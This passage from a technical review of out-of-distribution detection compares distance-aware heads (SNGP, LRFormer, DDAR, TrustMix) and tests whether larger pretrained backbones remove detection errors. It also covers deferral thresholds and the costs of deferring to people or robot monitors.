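On images, nearly all of the gain came from the head. The constraint helped most on BERT, the only pretrained network, the opposite of what one would expect if pretraining made the constraint unnecessary. But BERT is also the only transformer and the only model tested on language, so the comparison cannot show that pretraining is the reason.

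A better pretrained backbone may help as much as the constraint does. Podolskiy and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT with more pretraining, on the same intents. Its ordinary softmax confidence did about as well as SNGP on BERT, although the two groups' training set-ups may differ.

### Lipschitz-regularized attention

Ye and colleagues change the attention step itself. They cite earlier work that found training extremely slow with spectral normalization inside self-attention. Their model, LRFormer, replaces the dot product between tokens i and j with

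S_ij = −α · ||q_i − k_j||² / (||Q|| · ||X||),

where q_i and k_j are the query and key, ||Q|| is the overall size of the queries and ||X|| measures the largest input vector. (This α is a separate setting from the α for residual blocks.) A softmax then turns the scores into weights as usual, and a GP output layer is optional.

A small α makes attention almost uniform, which loses information, while a large α allows more stretching. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 56.4% with α = 1, 66.0% with α = 100 and 62.1% with α = 1,000. Even with α fixed, Ye and colleagues' bound for attention is divided by the size of the input, so it grows without limit as the input approaches zero. It is also only an upper bound, so it does not show that different inputs stay apart.

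The main LRFormer results compare it with published figures for other networks, so they cannot isolate the effect of attention. A smaller experiment trained six-layer transformers from scratch and used images of house numbers as the novel data.

| Model | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.755 | 0.783 |
| With DUE | 0.835 | did not converge |
| With SNGP | 0.828 | 0.813 |
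| LRFormer | 0.850 | 0.842 |

On CIFAR-10, LRFormer's lead over DUE and SNGP is smaller than the reported spread of 0.03 to 0.05. Its lead over SNGP is more convincing on CIFAR-100, where the spread is about 0.01. The experiment doesn't include a transformer with a GP head and ordinary attention, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the head.

Ye and colleagues also loaded ImageNet-pretrained weights into the feed-forward layers and position vectors, the parts that LRFormer shares with an ordinary transformer. AUROC rose from 0.850 to 0.913 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.842 to 0.869 on CIFAR-100. Pretraining therefore helped LRFormer, but this doesn't show whether the constraint helps a pretrained transformer, because there was no comparison with an ordinary transformer that started from the same weights.

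### Prototypes in DDAR

Another approach drops the Lipschitz constraint and changes only what follows the backbone. Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, call theirs DDAR. It works as follows:

1. Compute the backbone's feature vector z.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between z and each of m prototypes, which are vectors learned together with the network.
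3. Apply e^{−similarity} to each value, which gives a new vector with m entries.
4. Multiply this vector by a matrix for each class and measure its distance to the class centroid. A radial kernel turns each distance into a score between 0 and 1, and an input far from every centroid is uncertain.

Two extra loss terms are meant to keep the prototypes distinct and make each input depend on several of them. As printed, the first term has the wrong sign, since minimizing it would make the prototypes more alike.

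Concentrating a model's outputs around their mean does not always increase feature collapse. For example, dividing every feature by ten concentrates the outputs but leaves the relative distances between familiar and novel inputs unchanged. Zhang and colleagues' argument that small Lipschitz constants increase feature collapse because they concentrate the outputs is therefore only partly right.

The DDAR paper calls its features distance preserving, but its proposition gives only an upper bound on feature distances, which does not prevent collapse. The cosine step also discards the length of z. No head can undo a collapse in the backbone, so any protection has to come from training the backbone with the new loss.

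With BERT on CLINC, DDAR with 256 prototypes had an accuracy of 97.5%, a calibration error of 0.014 and an AUROC of 0.969. With 64 prototypes, its AUROC was 0.961. SNGP's AUROC was also 0.969, which suggests that BERT can match it without spectral normalization. However, the figures for plain BERT, SNGP and the ensemble are identical to those of Liu and colleagues, so Zhang and colleagues probably copied them instead of training all the models under the same conditions.

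The results on images are less clear. With house numbers as the novel set, DDAR had AUROCs of 0.949 on CIFAR-10 and 0.829 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.940 and 0.821 for SNGP. Liu and colleagues measured 0.960 and 0.846 for SNGP on a Wide ResNet, so DDAR's advantage may depend on the network.

### Penalties that preserve features

Training can also penalize a network for discarding information that the labels don't need. Reconstruction methods do this by requiring that the input can be rebuilt from the features. Zhang and colleagues report results for a related method, MIR, which regularizes the features to be more informative and then fits Gaussians to them. With house numbers as the novel set, MIR had an AUROC of 0.912 on CIFAR-10 and 0.788 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.928 and 0.763 for ordinary softmax confidence. These networks were not transformers. Reconstruction also rewards keeping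 details such as exact background pixels, which may not help to recognize a novel object.

With a pretrained backbone, a user can instead penalize movement away from the original features:

L = L_task + μ · average of ||h(x) − h₀(x)||²,

where h₀ is the backbone before tuning and μ sets the strength of the penalty. If no feature vector moves by more than r, no distance between two inputs changes by more than 2r. This holds for any architecture, including one with attention and layer normalization. But the penalty applies only to the training inputs, so novel inputs may move farther.

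A distance-preserving penalty kept classes separable when Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on house numbers, but that test did not include a distance head. The penalty also preserves poor distances as strongly as good ones, and frozen RoBERTa's distances between familiar and new classes of news are poor.

### Two readings of the gains

On one reading, the constraint protects a pretrained backbone during tuning by stopping a few task-relevant directions from growing so much that they dominate the others. The BERT ablation supports this reading, because the constraint raised AUROC even with an ordinary output layer.

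The other reading is that most of the benefit comes from the head and from ordinary regularization. Spectral normalization can shrink the features, which has the same effect on a GP as a longer length-scale, so choosing a better length-scale could bring the same gain without any constraint. The length-scale effect cannot explain the improvement with an ordinary output layer, but smaller weights might, since they can also reduce overconfidence. DDAR's result on BERT fits this reading too.

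Liu and colleagues also tested whether the constraint still helps when a network learns which differences matter from another source. They added AugMix, a form of data augmentation, and concluded that it narrowed the gap between SNGP and a GP head alone, but their AUROCs hardly support this. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and house numbers as the novel one, the gap was 0.011 without AugMix and 0.015 with it, both smaller than the spread between seeds. On CIFAR-10, the GP head alone scored slightly higher with and without AugMix.

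The BERT ablation is the closest to a controlled test of the constraint on a pretrained transformer, but it covers only one backbone and one dataset. A better experiment would start every run from the same checkpoint, use the same head and training schedule, and change only the constraint. It would test on both new classes from the same domain and inputs from other domains, because tuning affects the two differently. If AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.01 across seeds, the standard error of the difference between versions is about 0.008 with three runs per version and 0.0045 with ten.

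Each version would need its own length-scale, chosen on familiar data, so that a change in feature magnitude alone cannot produce a gain. Some runs should replace the constraint with stronger weight decay or the penalty on feature movement. A Mahalanobis head on the same features would show whether any improvement depends on the GP.

If the constraint protects pretrained distances, its advantage should appear with both heads, grow as tuning continues, and be larger for inputs from other domains, where full tuning damaged RoBERTa most. If the constraint works mainly as regularization, weight decay and a well-chosen length-scale should remove most of that advantage.

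## Whether larger models and more pretraining data are enough

The strongest version of the argument for scale is that a large enough backbone, pretrained on varied enough data, keeps every difference between inputs that a user might care about large enough for a simple distance head to detect. If this is right, constraints on training would add nothing, and two kinds of error should shrink towards zero as models grow: failing to recognize novel inputs because their features coincide with those of familiar inputs, and failing to recognize them because their features differ in a way the head doesn't detect.

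Hendrycks and colleagues gave early support for the idea in 2020 by reporting that pretrained transformers detected unfamiliar text better than older networks, although larger ones were not always more robust. In 2023, Dehghani and colleagues scaled a vision transformer to 22 billion parameters. Li and colleagues cite that work, along with the CIFAR results of Fort and colleagues, as evidence that size and pretraining reliably improve scores on detection benchmarks, but they dispute that the trend will solve the problem.

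### Accuracy under shift and detection of shift

Some of the evidence for scale concerns accuracy under shift, which is a different ability from detecting the shift. A model is accurate under shift if it still labels a blurred photograph of a dog as a dog, and it detects the shift if it flags the photograph as unusual. If the image belongs to a new class, only detection is possible, because none of the available labels is right.

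Detecting unfamiliar inputs can conflict with classifying altered images of familiar classes accurately. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 while also training it to be uncertain about a separate set of outlier images, a method called outlier exposure. The network became better at detecting most sets of new classes, but its accuracy on altered images of familiar classes fell by over 10%. Conversely, many network designs and augmentations are meant to keep predictions the same when an image changes, such as when an object shifts, which makes those predictions poorly suited to detecting the same changes.

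A benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs can easily count justified confidence as a failure. BART, a pretrained language model fine-tuned on the MultiNLI dataset to judge whether one sentence implies another, was 96.3% accurate on familiar pairs. SNLI poses the same task with sentences from image captions. When softmax confidence was used to distinguish SNLI pairs from familiar ones, its FPR95 was 95.6%, about what random scores would give. But if BART also classifies the SNLI pairs correctly, its confidence is appropriate, and the result is a failure only for a user who wants captions flagged.

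### Indistinguishable and irrelevant features

The network that placed dogs among cats is an extreme case of lost information. It was 95% accurate on airplanes, cats and trucks, yet the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. The network had no pretraining, so this case shows the effect of narrow labels but not how much larger models and more pretraining data would help.

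To find out what limits larger models, Li and colleagues took two ResNets and two vision transformers (ViTs) trained on ImageNet. The novel images came from Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000. For each combination they measured three AUROCs:

1. The Mahalanobis distance on all features, which needs only familiar data.
2. The Mahalanobis distance on the top principal components of the familiar and novel features together, keeping 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the highest AUROC.
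3. An oracle, their linear classifier trained on both kinds of features, tested on held-out examples.

Suppose the AUROC is 0.80 for the ordinary distance, 0.91 after choosing components and 0.93 for the oracle. The ordinary distance then has an error of 0.20. Of this, the oracle's error of 0.07 counts as due to indistinguishable features, and the 0.11 gained by choosing components counts as due to irrelevant features. The remaining 0.02 has some other cause.

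In the experiments, choosing components raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the ViTs, it closed nearly all of the gap between the ordinary distance and the oracle, so the features contained most of the evidence that the distance missed. However, the best components for one novel set did not suit the others. On ViT-S/16, the 32 components that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made Textures and iNaturalist harder to detect. A user without novel examples therefore cannot reproduce the gain. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which uses only familiar data, improved detection little or made it worse for the ViTs.

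A better model of the familiar features does not necessarily help either. On ResNet-50 features, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the fitted covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which treats every direction alike. At each step, the Gaussian model fitted familiar data worse but detected ImageNet-OOD better. Podolskiy and colleagues had found the opposite on fine-tuned RoBERTa.

The oracle's error limits only scores that are linear in the features, although Li and colleagues call it irreducible. Suppose a feature has mean zero for all inputs, but a standard deviation of 1 for familiar inputs and 3 for novel ones. No linear score can do better than guessing, but distance from the mean has an AUROC of 0.80. With ten such independent features, the AUROC is 0.999. The Mahalanobis distance is quadratic, so it could in principle beat the oracle. None of the scores that Li and colleagues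 tested did, so the oracle is a reasonable estimate of the limit for the heads people use.

### The oracle test on larger backbones

Li and colleagues repeated the test on twelve models, from a ResNet-18 to a DINOv2 ViT-G/14 pretrained on 142 million images. On ImageNet-OOD, the error from indistinguishable features fell slowly and was still above 5% for ViT-G/14.

The best of six practical scores also stayed below the oracle for every model, and choosing components using novel data closed much of that gap. Scale therefore reduced both kinds of error on this benchmark but eliminated neither.

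Softmax confidence improved too, but from a low starting point. The table gives its FPR95 in percent with ImageNet as the familiar set.

| Backbone | ImageNet-OOD | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2 | 71.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 68.6 | 54.3 |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 56.2 | 48.0 |

The backbones in this comparison differ in architecture, training objective and data as well as size, so we cannot attribute the trend to any one of these factors.

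### Newer frozen backbones

The best recent evidence that scale helps comes from Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. They froze three sizes of DINOv3, all pretrained on the same image collection, and fitted the marginal Mahalanobis distance, which needs no labels. ImageNet-200 contains 200 of ImageNet's classes. The table gives AUROCs.

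| Familiar / novel data | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-200 / SSB-Hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| ImageNet-200 / NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 |

The gains are large on the three near shifts. The error on NINCO fell from 0.300 to 0.092. Frozen features also now come close to fine-tuned ones on the test that Fort and colleagues made popular, in which CIFAR-100 is the familiar set and CIFAR-10 is the novel one. The ReSCOPED detector reached 0.943 on a frozen DINOv3 ViT-L. Fort and colleagues reached 0.955 with a fine-tuned ViT-B/16, and Ren and colleagues reached 0.67 with a frozen ViT-B/16.

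ReSCOPED trains a small diffusion model on the familiar features to estimate s(z), the gradient of their log-density, and then computes

T(z) = ||s(z)||² / (−Tr ∇s(z)).

If the features follow a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, s(z) = −z and the denominator is d, so T is ||z||²/d, which is close to 1 for typical vectors. ReSCOPED flags values of T that are rare among familiar inputs, whether high or low. A vector at the centre has T = 0, which is unusually low, so ReSCOPED can flag the very short vectors that the marginal Mahalanobis distance misses.

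The gap between the two detectors, averaged over the two ImageNet-200 tests, shrank from 0.093 on ViT-S to 0.037 on ViT-B and 0.005 on ViT-L. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as backbones get larger. But two detectors can have similar scores and both be far from the best score the features allow. On ViT-L each still has an average error between 0.11 and 0.12, and nobody can tell without an oracle test how much of that error a better head would remove.

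The gains also don't extend to every test. Larger backbones were slightly worse at detecting house numbers, although these AUROCs were already near the maximum. Newer pretraining had mixed effects. For ViT-B models from DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3, the AUROC on house numbers rose from 0.761 to 0.829 and then 0.990, but on CIFAR-100 it rose from 0.895 to 0.952 and then fell to 0.923. The pretraining sets grew from about 1.3 million images to 142 million and then 1.7 billion, but the training methods also changed.

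For text, Barkley and colleagues averaged the token vectors of frozen Qwen3 language models and again used the marginal Mahalanobis distance. They ran one test on CLINC150 and another on SST, in which film reviews were the familiar texts and other collections supplied the novel ones.

| Backbone | CLINC150 | SST |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.965 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.856 | 0.939 |
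| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.867 | 0.934 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.903 | 0.951 |

Larger models did steadily better on CLINC150, but on film reviews all three did worse than BERT, a much older and smaller model. Barkley and colleagues write that frozen backbones rival or outperform methods that use fine-tuning and labels. On CLINC150, this holds for the fine-tuned BERT detectors in their comparison, which reached at most 0.821, but not for Podolskiy and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa, which reached 0.984 with a head that used the intent labels. That RoBERTa is far smaller than the largest Qwen3.

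### Whether epistemic uncertainty vanishes with more data

Scaling up can also mean collecting more familiar data, which Li and colleagues expect to make epistemic uncertainty vanish everywhere. If Θ stands for a model's uncertain parameters and H for entropy, the uncertainty of its average prediction splits into two parts:

H(E[p(y|x, Θ)]) = E[H(p(y|x, Θ))] + I(Y; Θ).

The last term, the mutual information between the label and the parameters, is the epistemic part. It is large when plausible parameter settings give different predictions for x, and it reaches zero once the data leave only one plausible setting. In a three-class problem, Li and colleagues fitted a last-layer Laplace head to the features of a ResNet-18. As they added training data, detection performance fell toward that of an ordinary output layer.

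For a head of this kind, which has a fixed number of weights, the argument mostly holds. Take a single feature that equals 1 for every training input, a prior variance of 1, and the largest possible weight, 0.25, for each label. After n labels, the variance at feature value h is

v(h) = h² / (1 + 0.25n).

The variance at a novel input with h = 3 falls from 0.35 after 100 labels to 0.0036 after 10,000, although the input is as far from the training data as before. The head has only one weight, so familiar data that determine it reduce the variance for every input. In a head with more weights, the variance stays at its prior value only in directions where every training feature is zero. Real features usually vary at least slightly in every direction, so enough data would determine all the weights.

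By contrast, in a GP with a radial kernel and a length-scale of 0.5, the novel input at h = 3 is four length-scales from the training inputs. Its correlation with them is about 0.0003, so its variance stays close to 1 however many labels accumulate at h = 1. This reply to Li and colleagues still depends on the backbone keeping novel inputs away from h = 1, and it applies only partly to SNGP's layer, which has a fixed number of weights.

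Familiar features also rarely have a sharp boundary. If a feature is normally distributed, about one familiar input in 32,000 lies more than four standard deviations above the mean. A million training inputs would include about 32 of these, enough to make a GP fairly certain in a region where familiar inputs are very rare. A density head avoids this because it measures the share of training inputs near a point, which doesn't grow with the dataset, rather than their number.

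### Disagreement between large models

Because real datasets are finite, it matters how fast epistemic uncertainty shrinks as data is added. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, measured it with ensembles, dropout and other methods while varying the amount of training data. Classical theory predicts that it falls as 1/N with N training examples, but only for models in which different parameter values always give different predictions. Neural networks violate this condition, and the measured uncertainties followed power laws with a range of exponents. Ten times as much data would reduce uncertainty to 10% of its original value under the 1/N rule, but only to about 50% with an exponent of −0.3.

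Rosso and colleagues conclude that even large datasets typically leave meaningful epistemic uncertainty. In practice, this weakens the argument that such uncertainty vanishes with enough data. However, their test under distribution shift used corrupted CIFAR-10 images and included no new classes.

Model size may itself affect uncertainty. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, reports that epistemic uncertainty collapses as networks get larger, and suggests that a large network already acts as an ensemble of smaller ones. Suppose a wide network averages 100 independent subnetworks, each with a variance of 1. The average has a variance of 0.01, so two such networks nearly agree even on inputs where their subnetworks disagree strongly. To support this explanation, Kirsch recovered some of the uncertainty by extracting diverse subnetworks from a single large model. But uncertainty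 can also rise with size. Rosso and colleagues found that it did in ResNets under one method, though it fell in ViTs under dropout.

In language models, the decline is slow. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared predictions within several families of models and found that disagreement falls as N^−γ, where N is now the number of parameters and γ is between about 0.08 and 0.20. A model ten times larger therefore keeps 63% to 83% of the disagreement. They also tested one family on chess games, chemical formulas, sheet music and formal proofs, and found more disagreement on these than on ordinary web text. These results are averages over whole collections, so they don't show how well disagreement would identify a single unfamiliar text.

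Their analysis also explains what an ensemble cannot reveal. If E is the loss that no model could avoid, then

average member loss − E = (average member loss − ensemble loss) + (ensemble loss − E).

Disagreement among ensemble members corresponds to the part of the reducible loss that averaging removes. It misses the errors that remain after averaging, including those that all members share. If the members' average loss is 1.0, the ensemble's loss is 0.9 and the irreducible loss E is 0.5, disagreement accounts for only 0.1 of the 0.5 that better models could remove. The remaining errors shrink faster than disagreement as models grow, so disagreement accounts for a larger share, but it still doesn't reveal when all members discard the same information. For example, if every backbone ignores which way a dog faces because its pretraining objective rewards this, the members will agree about dogs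 facing in an unfamiliar direction.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that models disagree less when they share more of their training before branching. Several heads on one frozen backbone share all of the backbone's training, so they are likely to miss even more.

### Novel classes that pretraining included

Benchmarks can make scale look more effective than it would be on truly new inputs. Li and colleagues plotted the AUROC of softmax confidence against ImageNet accuracy for 54 models, covering nine architectures and six pretraining set-ups. On ImageNet-OOD, some of the best models had much higher AUROCs than others with almost the same accuracy. The models with higher AUROCs had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which is also the source of the photographs in ImageNet-OOD, so they had already learned from labelled examples of the supposedly novel classes.

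The result is relevant to a user whose novel inputs will be ordinary objects, but it is weaker evidence about inputs that pretraining never covered, such as a new kind of machine part. The CIFAR results of Fort and colleagues have the same problem. The problem is harder to check for backbones trained on web images, because a collection of 1.7 billion images probably contains most everyday objects in any benchmark. Part of DINOv3's improvement may therefore come from a larger model retaining more information about objects it saw in pretraining.

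A controlled test would be to pretrain two copies of a backbone, one without any dog images, and compare how well a head on each detects dogs. Without such a test, tissue scans like those Bolluyt and Comaniciu used are more informative than another set of common objects, because they are rarer in web collections.

### Familiar objects in novel sets

The opposite error occurs when a supposedly novel set contains familiar objects. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein built NINCO in 2023 to avoid this, inspecting its images by hand. If 20% of the supposedly novel images show familiar objects, a detector that classifies every image correctly will rank those images no higher than the ones in the familiar set. Its AUROC is then 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.90, and a detector that responds to an irrelevant difference in photographic style could score higher.

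Contamination would also make the backbone's error in the oracle test look larger than it is. A perfect backbone would have an oracle error of 5% if 10% of the novel images showed only familiar objects. Contamination on that scale is unlikely because ImageNet-OOD excludes classes that overlap with ImageNet's, but individual photographs can contain objects that their labels don't name. Many ImageNet photographs also show several objects, and scores based on softmax or logits separated these from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

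Contamination is an unlikely explanation for the gains that Barkley and colleagues measured, since the largest of them was on NINCO.

### Accuracy and the choice of detector

Larger models also classify familiar inputs better, and this alone can raise a softmax AUROC. Suppose a model gives the familiar images it misclassifies the same confidence scores as novel images, and gives all other familiar images higher scores. Raising its accuracy from 80% to 90% then raises its AUROC from 0.90 to 0.95, even if its features represent novelty no better than before. In the 54-model comparison, accuracy and AUROC rose together almost linearly at low and medium accuracy. On ImageNet-OOD, the relationship weakened above about 75% accuracy, where the pretraining data mattered more.

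*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, a benchmark from November 2025, reduces this confound by comparing novel images only with familiar images that the model classifies correctly. Better accuracy does not guarantee better detection, even within one architecture. Krumpl and colleagues, whose work the benchmark paper cites, studied 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. Averaged over 21 detectors, AUROC rose with accuracy up to the original training recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that gain accuracy through strong regularization.

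The main comparison does not vary pretraining in a controlled way, because the three training paradigms in the title are ways of teaching a classifier to estimate its own confidence. It does compare small convolutional networks trained from scratch with fine-tuned ViTs. On the convolutional networks, scores based on logits did best for near shifts, and scores based on feature geometry became more competitive for farther ones. On the ViTs, the best scores for farther shifts mostly measured how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features.

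The benchmark then tests whether a user could choose a detector from the geometry of familiar features alone. A predictor trained on one convolutional architecture recommended a shortlist of about eight detectors for each new model. On another convolutional architecture, the best detector in the shortlist had a 55% to 80% smaller shortfall from the best available detector than any fixed choice did. On fine-tuned ViTs, a random shortlist of the same length did better than the recommended one. On frozen DINOv2 and CLIP backbones, the predictor had an average shortfall of 8.08 for far shifts, compared with 0.85 for always using the Mahalanobis distance on unit-length features.

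The choice of detector also still mattered across 47 ImageNet classifiers, some pretrained on larger datasets. The Mahalanobis distance on unit-length features was the best of 21 detectors in 34% of cases, while the plain version was best in 6%. Barkley and colleagues saw two detectors converge within two families of backbones, so large differences could remain among other detectors and other families.

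## Using the distance score to defer or ask for help

A system can use a novelty score to decide whether to act on an input or defer by handing it to a person or a safer procedure. The system needs a threshold to make this decision, and AUROC doesn't help choose one because it summarizes performance across all thresholds.

### Setting a threshold on familiar data

The usual method needs no novel examples:

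1. Set aside familiar inputs that played no part in fine-tuning the backbone or fitting the head.
2. Compute their novelty scores and sort them.
3. Choose the share of familiar inputs to accept, such as 95%, and use the score at that point as the threshold.
4. Defer every new input with a higher score.

The inputs must be held out because a head usually fits its own training features better than new ones. In the extreme case of a nearest-neighbour head, each stored input is at distance zero from itself, so the threshold would be zero and the system would defer almost everything. With 1,000 held-out inputs, the share of familiar inputs that the system defers typically differs from 5% by about 0.7 percentage points. With 100, it differs by about 2.2.

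Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, 100 of them novel, and accepts 95% of the familiar ones. Suppose it also wrongly accepts 35.3% of the novel ones, which is the best average FPR95 in Janiak and colleagues' comparison of twelve vision transformers. It would then defer about 560 inputs, of which 495 are familiar and 65 are novel, and accept the other 35 novel inputs.

| | Familiar | Novel | Total |
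|---|---|---|---|
| System acts | 9,405 | about 35 | 9,440 |
| System defers | 495 | about 65 | 560 |

Only about one in nine deferred inputs is novel. Deferral reduces the share of novel inputs among those the system acts on from 1% to about 0.4%.

### Costs and the rate of novelty

Whether deferral is worthwhile depends on how harmful each mistake is. Suppose each deferral has a loss of 1 and each action on a novel input has a loss of C, ignoring other errors for now. Without deferral, the total loss is 100C. With deferral, it is 560 + 35C, which is lower if C is above about 9. If only 10 of the 10,000 inputs are novel, the system still defers about 500 familiar inputs but catches only six or seven novel ones, so C would have to exceed about 78 for deferral to reduce the total loss.

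The same reasoning gives a rule for a single input with score s. Deferring is cheaper if the chance that the input is novel exceeds 1/C, or equivalently if

p(s | novel) / p(s | familiar) > (1 − π) / (π(C − 1)),

where π is the share of novel inputs. With C = 50, the ratio has to exceed 2 if 1% of inputs are novel, and 20 if 0.1% are. If the ratio rises with the score, rarer novelty therefore calls for a higher threshold, and costlier mistakes call for a lower one.

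A user without novel examples cannot estimate the ratio but can still compare options. Accepting only 90% of familiar inputs would defer another 495 of them. With C = 50, this would be worthwhile only if it also caught at least 11 of the 35 novel inputs that the system now misses.

These calculations assume that the expert handles every deferred case correctly. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) cites research in which human intervention was unnecessary or did harm, so deferring can worsen the outcome as well as take up the expert's time.

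### Novel inputs and likely errors

A distance score finds unfamiliar inputs, which are not always the ones a model gets wrong. A classifier trained on photographs may correctly label a drawing of a cat, yet mislabel a familiar kind of photograph if it is blurred. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) similarly notes that, for robot controllers built on internet-pretrained models, it is often unclear how a change in conditions relates to the range in which the controller is reliable.

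Suppose the model in the example mislabels 4% of familiar inputs, or 396 in all, and distance is unrelated to these errors. Deferring 495 familiar inputs then avoids only about 20 of these errors. The system still makes about 376 errors on familiar inputs, compared with at most 35 on novel ones.

Selective prediction aims to avoid both kinds of error by having the system answer only when it is sufficiently certain. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Tran and colleagues tested Plex this way on retina scans. If all the novel inputs in the example belong to new classes, so that every answer to them is wrong, deferring by distance reduces coverage to 94.4% but lowers selective risk only from 5.0% to 4.4%.

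Predictive entropy, −Σ p_k log p_k, can detect many of the errors that the distance score misses. It is high when a classifier divides its probability among several classes, as it should for an ambiguous digit. It is low when the classifier labels a dog as a cat with probability 0.97, but the distance score may detect that error. A classifier should therefore usually defer if either score is too high.

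A robot may do better to stop only when its novelty score and the entropy of its sampled movements are both high. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) tested both rules on five tasks, such as stacking blocks and pushing a chair. To score novelty, they trained one network to copy a random network's outputs on features from successful runs. A large mismatch between the two networks marks an unfamiliar scene. They computed entropy over a batch of movements sampled from the controller, and set the thresholds for both scores using 10 to 50 successful runs per task.

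| Rule | Threshold | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high | varies during the run | 91% | 65% |
| Either score high | varies during the run | 100% | 5% |
| Both scores high | constant | 59% | 87% |
| Either score high | constant | 93% | 43% |

With the varying threshold, stopping on either score would interrupt nearly every successful run. The constant threshold guarantees a limit on false alarms in successful runs under familiar conditions. The varying threshold gave the best overall results but has no such guarantee. The image encoder was a ResNet-18, so the experiment is evidence about combining scores rather than about large backbones. Deferring only when both scores raise an alarm would be a poor rule for a classifier that is confidently wrong about new classes.

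### Falling back gradually with TrustMix

A system can also respond to distance by trusting its prediction less, without handing the input over. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, mix the model's prediction p_f with a fallback p₀ that the user chooses:

p(y|x) = T(x) · p_f(y|x) + (1 − T(x)) · p₀(y|x), with T(x) = 1 / (1 + e^{g(D(x))}).

This has the same form as the worst-case mixture that Liu and colleagues derived for SNGP, with T in place of the chance that the input is familiar. D is the marginal Mahalanobis distance, averaged over several layers in deeper networks. The function g is a small network with only positive weights, so trust never rises with distance and approaches zero as distance grows. Training fits g to held-out familiar data by maximizing the probability of the correct answers and leaves the original model unchanged. For regression, the default fallback is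 a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the model's predictions on the training set. Classifiers apply the same idea to their logits.

Suppose the model predicts 9 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the fallback is 5 with a standard deviation of 2. At T = 0.9, the mixture has mean 8.6 and standard deviation 1.4. At T = 0.5, the mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 2.5. As T approaches zero, the mean approaches 5 and the standard deviation approaches 2. The standard deviation is larger at T = 0.5 than near T = 0 because the two predictions have different means. A system that defers based on the mixture's variance could therefore accept a very distant input and defer a closer one, so D or T is a safer basis for deferral.

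The regression tasks were to predict weather, ship engine power, age from face photographs, and review scores. The table gives the median negative log-likelihood on shifted data (lower is better). Distance-aware scaling uses the same D but only widens the model's uncertainty. Scaled dropout averages several runs with random units switched off, then rescales the variance.

| Shifted data | Original model | Distance-aware scaling | Scaled dropout | TrustMix |
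|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted face photographs | 8.36 | 2.12 | 7.29 | 1.57 |
| Weather at other places and times | 1.64 | 2.25 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Unusual ship conditions | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| Google Play reviews | 1.54 | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.40 |
| Yelp reviews | 1.72 | 1.50 | 1.47 | 1.47 |

TrustMix had the best or equal best median on every row, but its lead was large only on faces. On faces, the original model became worse than the fallback at large distances, so moving to the fallback helped. On ImageNet, the original model was never worse than the fallback, even on the most distant images.

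For classification, Ziomek and colleagues compared TrustMix with standard calibration methods on corrupted images. On a ViT-B/16, TrustMix's calibration error under shift was 0.021, compared with 0.028 for the original model and 0.101 for temperature scaling. The difference from the original model is within the margin of error, and TrustMix did not improve the log-likelihood.

Most of these models are "pretrained" only in the sense that they had already been trained for the task. The face and CIFAR networks started from random weights, and only the review model, DistilBERT, had broad pretraining before its task training. The shifted datasets also contain no new classes, so the results are weak evidence about deferring on new kinds of object.

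In the same experiments, the rank correlation between the distance D and the model's loss was positive in every run, but it ranged from 0.49 on faces and 0.39 on ImageNet to 0.09 on Yelp reviews and 0.08 on ship power. Distance is therefore only a weak sign of error on some tasks. Removing the most distant examples from the held-out set harmed performance under shift more than removing the same number at random, so it is better to keep unusual but legitimate examples when calibrating.

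### Robots that stop or ask for help

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot monitor that checks whether a scene is unfamiliar and, if so, whether it is dangerous. An object detector describes the scene in words, a language model turns the description into a vector, and the monitor compares this vector with stored ones from normal operation. If the similarity falls below a threshold set to accept 95% of normal scenes, a larger language model judges whether the scene is dangerous. While that model runs, the robot's planner keeps several escape routes open.

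The first step took about 0.05 seconds on a drone's onboard computer, while GPT-4 took about 19 seconds to reason about a scene. In 500 simulated drone flights, the full system always reached the chosen safe area, while a planner that ignored the delay reached it 23% of the time. On a real drone, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground triggered the first step, and the second step correctly let the drone land.

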